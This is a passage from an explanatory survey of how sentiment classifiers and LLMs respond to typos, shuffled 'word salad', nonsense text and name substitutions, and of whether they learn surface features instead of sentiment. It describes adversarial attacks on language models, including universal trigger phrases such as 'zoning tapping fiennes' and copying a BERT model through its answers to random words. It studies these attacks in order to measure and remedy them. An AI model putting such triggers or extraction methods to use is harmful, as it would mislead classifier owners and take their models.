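Li, Yang and other colleagues extended the method in *Multiobjective Simulated Annealing-Based Stopwords Substitution for Rubbish Text Attack* (2026), published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The new program replaces words with stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". It treats the number of replaced words and the model's confidence as separate goals rather than combining them into one score, and one variant keeps the output more grammatical. According to the abstract, reproduced in SCHOLAT's *One paper has been accepted by IEEE TNNLS*, seven neural networks tested on six datasets again made the same predictions with even higher confidence. The abstract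 also describes the fault as pervasive in LLMs but doesn't name the models or give figures.

### Word salad

Shuffling a review requires no search, so it gives a better idea of how a model treats typical damaged text. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, altered the SST-2 validation reviews in seven ways and gave them to a RoBERTa model that was 94.0 percent accurate on the originals. They also had crowd workers judge whether altered texts were incomprehensible. Those judgements, in the last column, cover texts from all the tasks in the study. All figures are in percent:

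| Change to the text | Same label as before | Average confidence | Judged incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.75 | 7.8 |
| Sort the words alphabetically | 83.3 | 99.33 | 94.1 |
| Reverse their order | 82.5 | 99.25 | 95.6 |
| Shuffle them | 84.8 | 99.17 | 94.2 |
| Delete the less important half of the tokens | 82.5 | 99.32 | 85.8 |
| Replace that half with random tokens | 78.1 | 99.21 | 91.2 |
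| Replace that half with copies of an important token | 81.3 | 99.26 | 100 |
| Generate text with a crude translation program | 75.2 | 98.39 | 79.9 |

For the last change, the researchers trained separate translation programs on positive and negative reviews. Each took the first half of a review and produced text resembling a second half.

RoBERTa kept its original label in 75 to 85 percent of cases after the text was made meaningless, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing, and it was almost as confident as before. In one example, "old-form moviemaking at its best" became "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add", which no reader could recognize as praise, but the model labelled it positive with 99.98 percent confidence.

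The three changes that affect half of the tokens leave unchanged the ones that mattered most to the model, so they are partly designed to preserve its prediction. Sorting, reversing and shuffling don't protect those tokens in this way, and the model keeps its prediction at least as often.

A small difference between normal and scrambled text is easy to miss in the confidence figures. Shuffling the text more than tripled the average probability of the other label, from 0.25 to 0.83 percent.

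Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews. This model was 92.0 percent accurate on normal reviews, two points below the model trained on them. They take this as a sign that the models rely on the wrong kind of evidence, or at least on a kind that people would not use.

The result is less surprising for sentiment than it may seem. A word-count model ignores word order, so shuffling its training reviews makes no difference. RoBERTa had also already been trained on ordinary text, so it only had to learn from the shuffled reviews which words and phrases go with which label.

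Word order seems to add little to accuracy on SST-2. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on sentiment. The extra training made it more sensitive to scrambling, and it kept 77 percent of its correct labels on shuffled reviews, compared with 84 percent for the ordinary version. But its average accuracy on normal reviews was no better, at 94.2 percent compared with 94.5 percent. The extra training slightly improved results on the experiment's other four tasks.

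### Is a shuffled review really meaningless?

Gupta and colleagues assume that their changes erase all evidence of the label, so a reliable model would have to guess, and its confidence would be near 0.50. Their results contradict this assumption for shuffled reviews. RoBERTa still gave its original label 85 percent of the time, and it had not trained on these validation reviews, so the shuffled words must have carried some evidence of the label.

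Pham and colleagues shuffled "the film's performances are thrilling" three times, and RoBERTa labelled every version positive with a confidence of 1.00. The evidence for that label is the word "thrilling", which remains in each version. They then examined the sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65 percent of the set. In each sentence, they identified the word that most influenced the prediction and looked it up in a list of positive and negative words. About 57 percent of these words were on the list. When the word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94 percent of the time.

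Pham and colleagues conclude that one word is enough to predict at least 60 percent of SST-2 labels. Their counts directly support this for only 37 percent of the sentences (57 percent of 65 percent). The 60 percent figure holds only if the words missing from the list are about as predictive as the words on it.

Shuffling can still destroy information about sentiment. "Not a dull film but a good one" and "not a good film but a dull one" have the same words and opposite sentiments. Such cases are apparently uncommon in SST-2. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), which uses language models to put scrambled words back in order, suggests that sentence structure may often be redundant in English more generally.

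The right confidence for a shuffled review is therefore between 0.50 and the confidence for the original. If RoBERTa labels 94 percent of normal reviews correctly and shuffling leaves 84 percent of its labels unchanged, it should label about 80 percent of shuffled reviews correctly. Its average confidence on them was 0.99, far above the 0.80 or so expected of a calibrated model.

The crowd workers in the table judged whether a text was comprehensible, not whether they could recognise its sentiment, which is harder to establish. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes odd sentences that make sense in a suitable context from pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", that makes sense in no context. A shuffled review may still convey a feeling even if it is pure nonsense as a statement.

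The word-salad study used inference for its main human labelling test, but its appendix includes a test on sentiment. Workers labelled altered SST-2 reviews after "reconstructing the inputs to the best of their abilities". They correctly labelled 83 percent of the normal reviews and 49 percent of the altered ones, the latter no better than guessing.

The 49 percent combines every kind of alteration, including those that delete or replace words, but it suggests that the workers did badly on the reordered reviews too. If they had labelled 75 percent of the sorted, reversed and shuffled reviews correctly, and there were equal numbers of each of the seven kinds, they would have had to score about 30 percent on the other four, well below what guessing would give.

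This looks like strong evidence that people can't do what RoBERTa does, but it is hard to believe that readers would hesitate over a jumbled sentence containing "thrilling". The workers also mislabelled 17 percent of the normal reviews, nearly three times RoBERTa's error rate, so some of them may not have been trying very hard. Pham and colleagues mention research in which people respond to scrambled sentences as strongly as to normal ones, provided that closely related words stay near each other. Separate sentiment judgements of shuffled reviews by careful readers would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published any.

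### Teaching a classifier to reject nonsense

A company may want to set scrambled text aside even if it contains some evidence of sentiment. Networks like BERT can recognise scrambled text. Pham and colleagues found that networks trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical classified most shuffled sentences as unacceptable. Training on SST-2 does not require networks to distinguish shuffled sentences from ordinary ones.

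Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies. The simplest rejects a text if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Another adds altered texts to the training data and rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over the labels when it processes them, before applying a threshold. The third uses the same altered texts to teach the model an additional label, "invalid". These are the results for SST-2, in percent:

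| Remedy | Accuracy on normal reviews | Altered reviews rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 0 |
| Threshold only | 90.4 | 35.8 |
| Training for low confidence, plus a threshold | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| "Invalid" label | 92.8 | 96.4 |

The confidence threshold alone performs worst on both measures. Scrambled reviews get almost the same confidence scores as real ones, so a threshold high enough to catch many scrambled reviews also rejects real ones.

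Standard methods for improving calibration don't solve this problem either. When Gupta and colleagues tried three of them on an inference task, the model kept its label for 80 to 82 percent of the reordered texts, compared with 82 percent before. These methods match confidence to accuracy on normal text, but the model can remain just as overconfident about text unlike its training data.

Feng and colleagues also trained their models to have low confidence on reduced texts. Afterwards, input reduction left an average of 5.0 words of the passage questions, up from 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions did not suffer. Training on texts with randomly deleted words did not have this benefit. Li and colleagues had partial success when they added 500 of their preposition texts to BERT's training data. Their program could then replace only 75 percent of the content words in a review, down from 96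 percent. Adding 2,000 texts worked no better.

The 96 percent for the "invalid" label is probably too optimistic for practical use, because the model was tested on the same kinds of nonsense it was trained on. In another experiment, which used pairs of texts, the researchers trained a model on one kind of nonsense and tested it on the others. After training on shuffled text, it rejected 99.9 percent of reversed texts, but only 49 percent of those with random replacements and 33 percent of those with deleted words. None of the tests included random typing such as "asdf qwerty".

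False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed nonsense. Adding the "invalid" label lowered accuracy on normal reviews by 1.3 points. If that loss comes entirely from the model rejecting real reviews, and one message in a thousand is nonsense, a company would discard about 13 real reviews for every piece of nonsense it caught. Misspelled reviews might be rejected more often, since their text is also unusual, but the study doesn't test them.

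### Large language models and scrambled text

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight LLMs, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on texts with shuffled words or without, for example, their nouns. They report that performance on SST-2 mostly survived, as it had in earlier experiments with fine-tuned networks. Most of their detailed results concern inference. They measure the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

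share retained = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on normal text − chance)

By this formula, the fine-tuned networks in Pham and colleagues' experiment retained 68 percent on shuffled SST-2 sentences, counting only sentences they had originally classified correctly.

On the inference dataset MNLI, the LLMs that answered without reasoning first retained 36 to 70 percent when the nouns were missing. On ANLI, for which annotators wrote sentences meant to fool strong models, the same LLMs retained only 14 to 29 percent, so the amount retained evidently depends heavily on the dataset. Model size mattered much less. On MNLI, OLMo 3 retained 68 percent with 7 billion parameters and 70 percent with 32 billion.

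Damaged text also made the LLMs favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52 percent of the normal MNLI items and to 87 percent of those without nouns. Judged by raw accuracy, it appeared to retain only 22 percent of its performance. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score, it retained 49 percent.

Tests that count unchanged labels can be hard to interpret. A sentiment classifier that labelled every scrambled review "negative" would keep its original label for about half of a balanced set. Random guessing would give the same result, which Gupta and colleagues treat as ideal, but this classifier could assign complete confidence to every label.

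LLMs may also have been trained on the test material, so they could recognise a sentence even after scrambling. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of this on inference tasks. Items whose text appeared in OLMo's training data were no more robust than the others, and the LLMs also retained much of their performance on newly written items. They did not make these comparisons for SST-2, whose sentences have been online for years.

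None of these tests included an answer for text that made no sense. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis required a one-word answer from a fixed list. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) includes shuffled film reviews, but the model can answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the review is positive, so any rejection has to come from a separate estimate of confidence. No published study appears to have given current LLMs scrambled reviews and a third option such as "this text makes no sense". Such a test would be inexpensive to run. It should also include ordinary misspelled reviews, because a model that rejected those too would be of little use.

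## Learned associations that neutral and nonsense words expose

Sentiment classifiers link many names of countries and cuisines to one label or the other, much as they may treat profanity as a negative cue. These names express no opinion, whereas a shuffled review still contains opinion words such as "thrilling" that give a classifier some evidence. A substitution probe measures the learned associations by changing one word in a neutral sentence and recording how far the log-odds of "positive" move.

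### France and Afghanistan

The best-known example concerns a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. Its description page, or model card, is Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, named after the company that hosts it. The card gives the model's accuracy on the SST-2 development set as 91.3 percent. It also gives the model's scores for the sentence "This film was filmed in" with two different countries at the end:

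| Country | P(positive) | Odds of positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.89 | 8.1 | +2.1 |
| Afghanistan | 0.08 | 0.087 | −2.4 |

The association of one word relative to another is the difference between the two log-odds:

association of A relative to B = log-odds with A − log-odds with B

The odds of a positive label are about 93 times as high with France as with Afghanistan, a difference of about 4.5 in log-odds.

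The model may lean towards one label whatever the text, and the words "This film was filmed in" may have associations of their own. Both sentences share these effects, so subtracting one score from the other removes them, provided the effects simply add up. But the difference doesn't show whether the model treats France as unusually positive or Afghanistan as unusually negative. To find out, the tester has to try many countries and compare each one with the average.

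Many people use this model without choosing it, because Hugging Face's software selects it when a programmer asks for sentiment analysis without naming a model. The course notes *Cours 6 : Transformers, principes et usage* reproduce a message showing this default.

### Cuisines, babies and locusts

Readers of a linguistics blog tried the same model on food. In the post Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) and the comments below it, they report that the model rated proposals to go out for Cantonese, Tunisian or Polish food, or for barbecue, as negative with at least 96 percent confidence. Indian food was positive, at 0.86. They then tried "Let's go eat" with stranger endings:

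| Ending | P(positive) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| babies | 0.97 | +3.5 |
| dogs | 0.97 | +3.5 |
| cats | 0.94 | +2.8 |
| curried locusts | 0.69 | +0.8 |
| locusts | 0.07 | −2.6 |

The post points out that these scores seem to match neither the writer's feeling nor public opinion. But the result for babies is not as bad as it looks, because a person who writes "Let's go eat babies" does sound keen. The result for Polish food is harder to defend, because somebody who suggests going out for it presumably likes it.

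Adding "curried" to the sentence about locusts raised the log-odds by about 3.5. The word may have a positive association in any sentence, or it may interact with "locusts" by turning them from a plague into a dish. A single sentence can't distinguish these explanations, but putting "curried" in front of ten other foods would. Another reader found that the model rated "I want to buy" followed by a brand of car as negative, and "I bought" followed by the same brand as positive. Testing car brands with only one of these openings could therefore give a misleading picture of how the model treats them.

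### General training or sentiment training

A fine-tuned model can learn associations from its general training on ordinary text or from the labelled reviews. Aurélien Géron, who mapped the DistilBERT model's scores for every country, argued that the associations came from general training. Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?* describes the exchange that followed. Géron noted that Germany, unlike most of Western Europe, scored negative, and attributed this to the Second World War rather than to German films. Nils Reimers, a researcher at Hugging Face, blamed the model's design, which has no neutral label and so must label a neutral statement positive or negative.

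The missing neutral label explains why the model has to give a wrong answer, but not why it gives opposite answers for France and Afghanistan. A small test with a Malay model that has a neutral label also counts against Reimers's explanation. In Malaya's *Sentiment bias towards countries*, a page from the makers of a Malay language toolkit, the model rated the Malay version of the film sentence 93 percent negative with Malaysia and 90 percent neutral with Israel. A neutral label evidently doesn't remove the associations, although it gives the model an answer for sentences that don't trigger them.

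Robyn Speer had already shown in 2017 that general training can be enough. In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Speer built a classifier from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from large amounts of ordinary text, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Speer trained the classifier only on a published list of positive and negative words. It labeled words from the list that were held back from training with 95 percent accuracy.

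The program scores a sentence by averaging the log-odds of its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with Chinese food 1.41, and with Mexican food 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" −0.47. These last two sentences have four words each and differ only in the name, so the names themselves differ by about 10.8 in log-odds. The sentiment training data consisted of opinion words, so the program can't have learned from it that one name is better than another. The difference must come from the words that appear near each name in ordinary text.

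Speer confirmed this by changing the vectors but not the sentiment training. The test used 153 first names in four groups: typically white, black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The F-value in the table compares differences in sentiment scores between the groups with differences within them. A value near 1 would mean that a name's group made no difference to its score.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on opinion words | F-value for names |
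|---|---|---|
| word2vec, from news articles | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, adjusted to reduce prejudice | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Speer concludes that reducing prejudice does not lower accuracy. That holds for this test, but Numberbatch, which Speer develops, draws on a database of facts about words as well as on ordinary text. The higher accuracy may come from the database rather than the adjustment. Speer tried adding 800 neutral words to the training list, with a strong incentive to label words neutral, and the results barely changed, which is further evidence that the lack of a neutral label isn't the main problem.

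DistilBERT is a harder case because film reviews mention countries too, so its associations could come from general training or from the SST-2 reviews. Researchers could separate the two by changing one stage of training and keeping the other fixed. They could delete every SST-2 item that names a country, fine-tune DistilBERT again and repeat the probe. Any remaining difference between France and Afghanistan could not have come from labels attached to those names. In the reverse experiment, a network with no general training would learn from SST-2 alone, so its associations would have to come from the reviews. The two results need not add up to the original 4.5, because fine-tuning also determines which of the things a model has learned about Afghanistan count as evidence of a negative review.

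### From one sentence to real texts

A word that greatly shifts the score of a neutral sentence may still change few labels. Suppose replacing France with Afghanistan lowered every review's log-odds of being positive by 4.5. A review with a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.09 and change its label. One with a probability of 0.9975, the RoBERTa model's average confidence in the word-salad study, would drop only to about 0.81 and keep its label. In practice, the shift probably varies with the other words in the review. When CheckList replaced place names in real tweets, 7.6 percent of BERT's predictions changed.

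The wording of the test sentence can also reveal or hide an association. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, had an LLM write test sentences that mention a person from some social group, and then versions that differed only in the group. They ran these on 14 popular sentiment models. A test failed if any two versions got different labels or if their scores differed by more than 0.2. These are the average failure rates for the sentences written by ChatGPT:

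| What varied | Number of groups | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% |
| Age | 3 | 11.0% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% |

The failure rates for nationality and gender are not directly comparable, because five nationalities make ten pairs, any of which can fail the test, while "he" and "she" make only one. This difference may partly explain the low rate for gender.

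Finding no association with one sentence is weak evidence that a model has none, because some models passed a test and then failed it after a slight rewording. In one case, swapping "he" and "she" made no detectable difference in a sentence that began "He immersed himself in coding", but made one in a sentence that began "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created". On average, the original sentences exposed about 118 differences per model, and rewording them exposed about 58 that the originals had missed.

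Another approach is to change words in real texts. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the names of people in 8,891 tweets with common names from 15 countries. With a widely used sentiment model for Twitter, the number of positive labels fell by 4.0 percent with French names and by 6.5 percent with Spanish ones, with the other countries in between. The number fell even with American and British names, so most of the drop seems to come from the replacement itself, perhaps because a random name fits the tweet less well. Nationality accounts for a difference of 2.5 points at most, far smaller than the contrast on the DistilBERT model card. But the effect depends on the task. In a related model that detects emotions, Moroccan names increased the number of "anger" labels by 60 percent.

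To find out where the shifts came from, Barriere and Cifuentes also measured how unexpected each version of a tweet was to the underlying language model, which had learned from unlabelled text. Versions with more familiar names tended to get a higher probability of "positive". The average correlation was only 0.14, so familiarity explains a small part of the variation, but the result suggests that training on unlabelled text contributed to the shifts.

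### Probes of large language models

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) later applied substitution probes to LLMs on a much larger scale in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They chose 450 sentences from news articles that would make sense with any politician's name, and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into them. They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. They repeated the test in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million answers.

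In every language, every model gave some sentences different labels depending on which politician they named. On average, politicians of the left and centre got more positive labels than those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger associations than smaller ones from the same family. These differences are errors, because a sentence that praises someone for helping to end a conflict praises that person whoever it is, whereas a non-neutral score for "Let's go eat locusts" may not be an error.

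A politician's name also indicates gender and nationality, and a model might respond to those instead of to the person. To control for this, Elbouanani and colleagues gave each politician an invented counterpart of the same gender, age and country. With the invented names, most of the political differences disappeared, though women's names still scored slightly higher than men's. Accuracy also improved slightly in most cases, so the models' learned associations with the politicians had been interfering with how they classified the sentences.

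In a follow-up, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) extended the probe to countries and companies. They tested 16 open models and collected 1.9 billion data points, using about 1,000 sentences for each task. The tasks included classifying sentiment, judging financial risk and judging violations of international law. For each sentence, they measured how many standard deviations a name's score was from the average for all names. Averaged over all tasks, Sweden scored 0.62 above the average and North Korea 1.26 below it. Among companies, Google scored highest, at 0.82.

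These figures rank the names but don't show how many labels would change. If a model is nearly certain of the label whichever name appears, the scores for a sentence hardly vary, and one standard deviation may be a change in probability from 0.998 to 0.999. The ranking seems to hold outside the artificial sentences, which GPT-5.1 wrote. For Llama 3 70B, the names' scores in those sentences correlated strongly (mostly above 0.8) with their scores in real news, tweets and financial texts.

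The follow-up also compared models before and after training to follow instructions. The associations had the same direction in both, so they must largely predate that training. Elbouanani and colleagues report that the average size of the associations fell from 0.432 to 0.346 with the training, but they give the same two numbers for the variation between languages, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

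A simpler test is to remove the name. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) defines a company's bias as the difference between an LLM's scores for a financial text with and without the company's name. The score without the name serves as a natural baseline, which a comparison of two names lacks. However, some sentences don't make sense without a name, so the test can't be used on them.

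None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026. *BIPOLAR* (2025), which examined statements about a conflict between two parties, provides one hint about closed models. When the prompt specified a nationality or a language, the sentiment scores of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini shifted much less on average than those of Llama and Mistral. But this test changed the model's instructions rather than the text being classified, so it doesn't show that the closed models have weaker associations with country names.

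### Three words that change most positive labels

A tester who uses substitution probes has to guess which words to try. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had a program search for them instead. It looked for a short phrase that would push a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of any review. The program could not use words from a list of opinion words, so "awful" and "amazing" were unavailable. These are the results for two LSTMs trained on two-label SST, with accuracy in percent on the reviews whose labels the phrase was meant to change:

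| Model | Phrase | Intended change | Accuracy without phrase | With phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads words | zoning tapping fiennes | Positive to negative | 86.2 | 29.1 |
| Reads words | comedy comedy blutarsky | Negative to positive | 86.6 | 23.6 |
| Reads characters (ELMo) | u^{b | Positive to negative | 89.1 | 51.5 |
| Reads characters (ELMo) | m&s~ | Negative to positive | 90.1 | 52.2 |

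Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" changed the label of about two thirds of the positive reviews that the model had classified correctly. A single added word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46 percent, and ten words lowered it to 13 percent. Because the same phrase works on most reviews, the learned associations must be strong enough to outweigh many different kinds of praise, whereas a typo chosen for one sentence might work only because of a quirk of that sentence.

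The word phrases look like products of a film-review dataset. Fiennes is the surname of several actors, and Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*. Such names probably occur in very few SST reviews. If all of those reviews have the same label, the data contain no counterexamples, and the model may treat the name as strong evidence for that label. Training on phrases could make this worse, because one hostile sentence about an actor can supply many negative training items that contain the name.

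However, Wallace and colleagues didn't check this explanation for sentiment. They did check it for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the inference task, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is zero if a word occurs with a label as often as chance would predict, and positive if it occurs more often. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for the label "contradiction". Adding it to pairs in which one sentence followed from the other made a model label 99.4 percent of them contradictions. For SNLI, the phrases clearly reflect patterns in the training labels. Calculating the same value for "fiennes" and "zoning" would show whether this is also true of SST. If it is not, the associations might come from the word vectors, as in Speer's classifier.

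The strings that fooled the character model can't have come from patterns in the reviews, since no reviewer writes "u^{b". They show how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar input. Some successful phrases therefore reveal a lot about the data and others very little, and a phrase's effect on accuracy doesn't show which kind it is.

Like the results for chosen typos, these figures describe extreme cases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that phrases like "zoning tapping fiennes" are ungrammatical and easy to detect with simple rules, and looks for more natural phrases that also work on any review.

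### A copy trained on nonsense

If a classifier's answers to nonsense were arbitrary, nobody could learn anything about sentiment from them. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested this idea in an extreme form. They collected the answers of a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 to about 67,000 sequences of random words, and trained a second BERT model on those answers alone. The second model had no access to real reviews or to labels that people had assigned. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers to Wikipedia sentences. The table gives results on the real SST-2 development set:

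| Model | Accuracy | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | |
| Copy from random words | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Copy from Wikipedia sentences | 91.4% | 94.9% |

The copy trained on nonsense was only three points less accurate than the original, so the original's answers to the random sequences must have contained consistent information about which words go with which label. Individual answers look absurd: the original rated "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society" as positive with 99 percent confidence. But across thousands of sequences, a word that raises the score does so repeatedly while the words around it change.

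The random sequences carried some sentiment because they drew on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, and some of those words have pleasant or unpleasant meanings. One sequence that ended in "inspiration", for instance, was 85 percent positive. But the sequences lacked grammar, so the copy's success fits the earlier finding that shuffled SST-2 sentences mostly keep their labels.

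Like the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled reviews, the copy also had a head start from its general training. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this head start mattered on a question-answering task. A network without BERT's general training scored 79.5 out of 100 when it learned from a BERT model's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 when it learned from answers to random words. They didn't repeat this for sentiment, where the loss might be smaller because the task is simpler.

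The copy also repeated roughly 70 percent of the original's mistakes. The original was wrong on 6.9 percent of the reviews, and the accuracies and rate of agreement imply that both models were wrong on about 4.8 percent. Two BERT models trained separately on real reviews would also share many errors, because some reviews are hard for any model of this type. Without a measure of that overlap, it is unclear how many of the mistakes the copy learned from the nonsense.

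## Do these failures show that models learn surface features instead of sentiment?

BERT labels more than 90 percent of film reviews correctly, yet a single typo can reverse its answer, and the closely related RoBERTa labels scrambled reviews with 99 percent confidence. It is tempting to conclude that such models never learned sentiment at all. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A system that had learned sentiment would ignore changes that leave the feeling alone, and it would be unsure about text that expresses no feeling.
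2. Sentiment classifiers fail both of these tests.
3. So they have learned surface features, which are properties of the wording that tend to go with a label in the training data without expressing the writer's feeling.

### What learning sentiment does and doesn't guarantee

Training on reviews determines how a model treats reviews, but not how it treats other text. Two classifiers could give identical, correct answers for every film review ever written, yet differ on "asdf qwerty", with one giving "positive" a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.99. No labelled review could have led training to favour one over the other. The overconfident classifier has a fault that may matter to a company, but it tells praise from complaint just as well. In the experiments on rejecting nonsense, RoBERTa learned to do so with little loss of accuracy on normal reviews, which also suggests that handling nonsense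 is largely separate from judging sentiment.

Typos raise a different problem because the error occurs in reading the word, before sentiment is involved. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "rathee" into "rat" and "##hee". Similarly, a person who misreads "beautiful" as "dutiful" on a smudged photocopy may get the reviewer's verdict wrong, but this wouldn't show that they don't know what praise is.

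The lack of a neutral label is a weaker excuse for these failures. A two-label model has to call a neutral sentence positive or negative, but it can do so with low confidence.

Typos also test only invariance, which is whether a model keeps the same label when the sentiment hasn't changed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. A model that has learned sentiment well but handles misspellings poorly would fail many typo tests, so a researcher has to change the sentiment to find out what the model has learned about it.

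### How widespread the failures are

The evidence that classifiers fail on both typos and scrambled text is much stronger for some models than for others. In the more credible tests, a random typo changed at most about a tenth of the answers. The alarming figures come from programs that search for a damaging typo. Studies more consistently find overconfidence about scrambled text, but mainly in fine-tuned networks with two labels.

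In a 2023 study of robustness, Gupta and colleagues collected the tests used in 177 papers and ran many of them on 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Models for inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension still failed many of the test sets designed to be difficult, but sentiment classifiers did not. Gupta and colleagues consider these sets largely solved for sentiment, and they warn against robustness research that uses only models of BERT's generation. Most of the results that seem to show most strongly that models learn surface features instead of sentiment come from that generation.

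### Sentiment words as evidence

Even a model that failed every test might be relying on the right words. When a typo in an opinion word changes a prediction, the model was plausibly treating the correctly spelled word as praise or blame, as it should. If the model had looked only at the length of the review or the names of the actors, these typos would have had little effect on its predictions.

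Shuffled reviews are similar, since words like "thrilling" are still good evidence of the reviewer's verdict when their order changes. But a model that scores "France" and "Afghanistan" differently is using a surface feature. The failures therefore have more than one cause, and only some of them support the conclusion that models learn surface features instead of sentiment.

The word "thrilling" usually signals praise in film reviews, but a model that always counts it as praise makes an error when the rest of the text reverses its meaning, as in "far from thrilling". Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this a shortcut, which is partly a question of definition.

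### When a correlation is spurious

The strictest answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A competency problem, as they define it, is a two-label task in which

P(positive | the text contains the word) = 0.5

for every word. "Amazing" is their own example. It occurs mostly in favourable reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also occur after a negation, in a metaphor or in a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't base a judgement on the word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful for building an accurate classifier. Their point is that its success then shows how often people use the word in praise, and doesn't show that the machine can work out what a sentence means.

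They also explain why such correlations appear in practically every dataset. Suppose that half of all possible texts with "amazing" are positive and half negative, but that writers discard a share r of the negative ones before anyone collects them. For every 50 positive texts, 50 × (1 − r) negative ones remain, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 50 / (50 + 50 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the probability is 0.56. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this probability, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. The usual test statistic divides the excess over 0.5 by its standard error, 0.5/√n, where n is the number of texts that contain the word. With 100 such texts, the statistic is 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is 11. Gardner and colleagues present the discarding only as a rough description of the result, not as a theory of how people write.

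*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) replies with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels, and the two correlations have the same status under the strict definition. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

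Eisenstein then builds a toy grammar to find out when a word would carry no information. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Let a be the share of positive sentences that are direct ("was great") and not negated ("wasn't disappointing"). Let b be the share of negative sentences that are direct ("was disappointing") and not negated ("wasn't great"). If half of the sentences are positive, then

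P(positive | positive adjective) = a / (a + 1 − b)

When 90 percent of both kinds are direct, this is 0.90. It falls to 0.50 only if a + b = 1, which means that "wasn't great" is as common in complaints as "was great" is in praise. Negation carries no information about sentiment only if a = b. Both conditions hold only when writers negate exactly half of their sentences, whether they are praising or complaining. Nobody writes like that, so the strict definition counts correlations as spurious even in collections that aren't biased in any ordinary sense.

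In the balanced case, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. "Pizza" is the opposite case, since it can predict the label without affecting the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that the harmful correlations are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word wouldn't change the correct label. Statistics alone can't identify these correlations. Somebody has to know, for example, that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

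Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for judging what a classifier has learned, because it separates cases that the strict one treats alike. "Thrilling" passes, while "Afghanistan" and probably "Fiennes" fail. Swear words are harder to place, since removing one often weakens a feeling and occasionally reverses it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such mixed cases, in which the label partly depends on the feature, are more common in language tasks. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that balancing a dataset too thoroughly, in an attempt to remove every correlation, discards meaningful information along with the spurious kind.

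Eisenstein's reply doesn't fully answer the strict view, because a model can rely only on words that matter and still fail to combine them. To detect that failure, researchers need texts in which the sentiment changes but most of the words stay the same.

### Reviews edited to reverse their label

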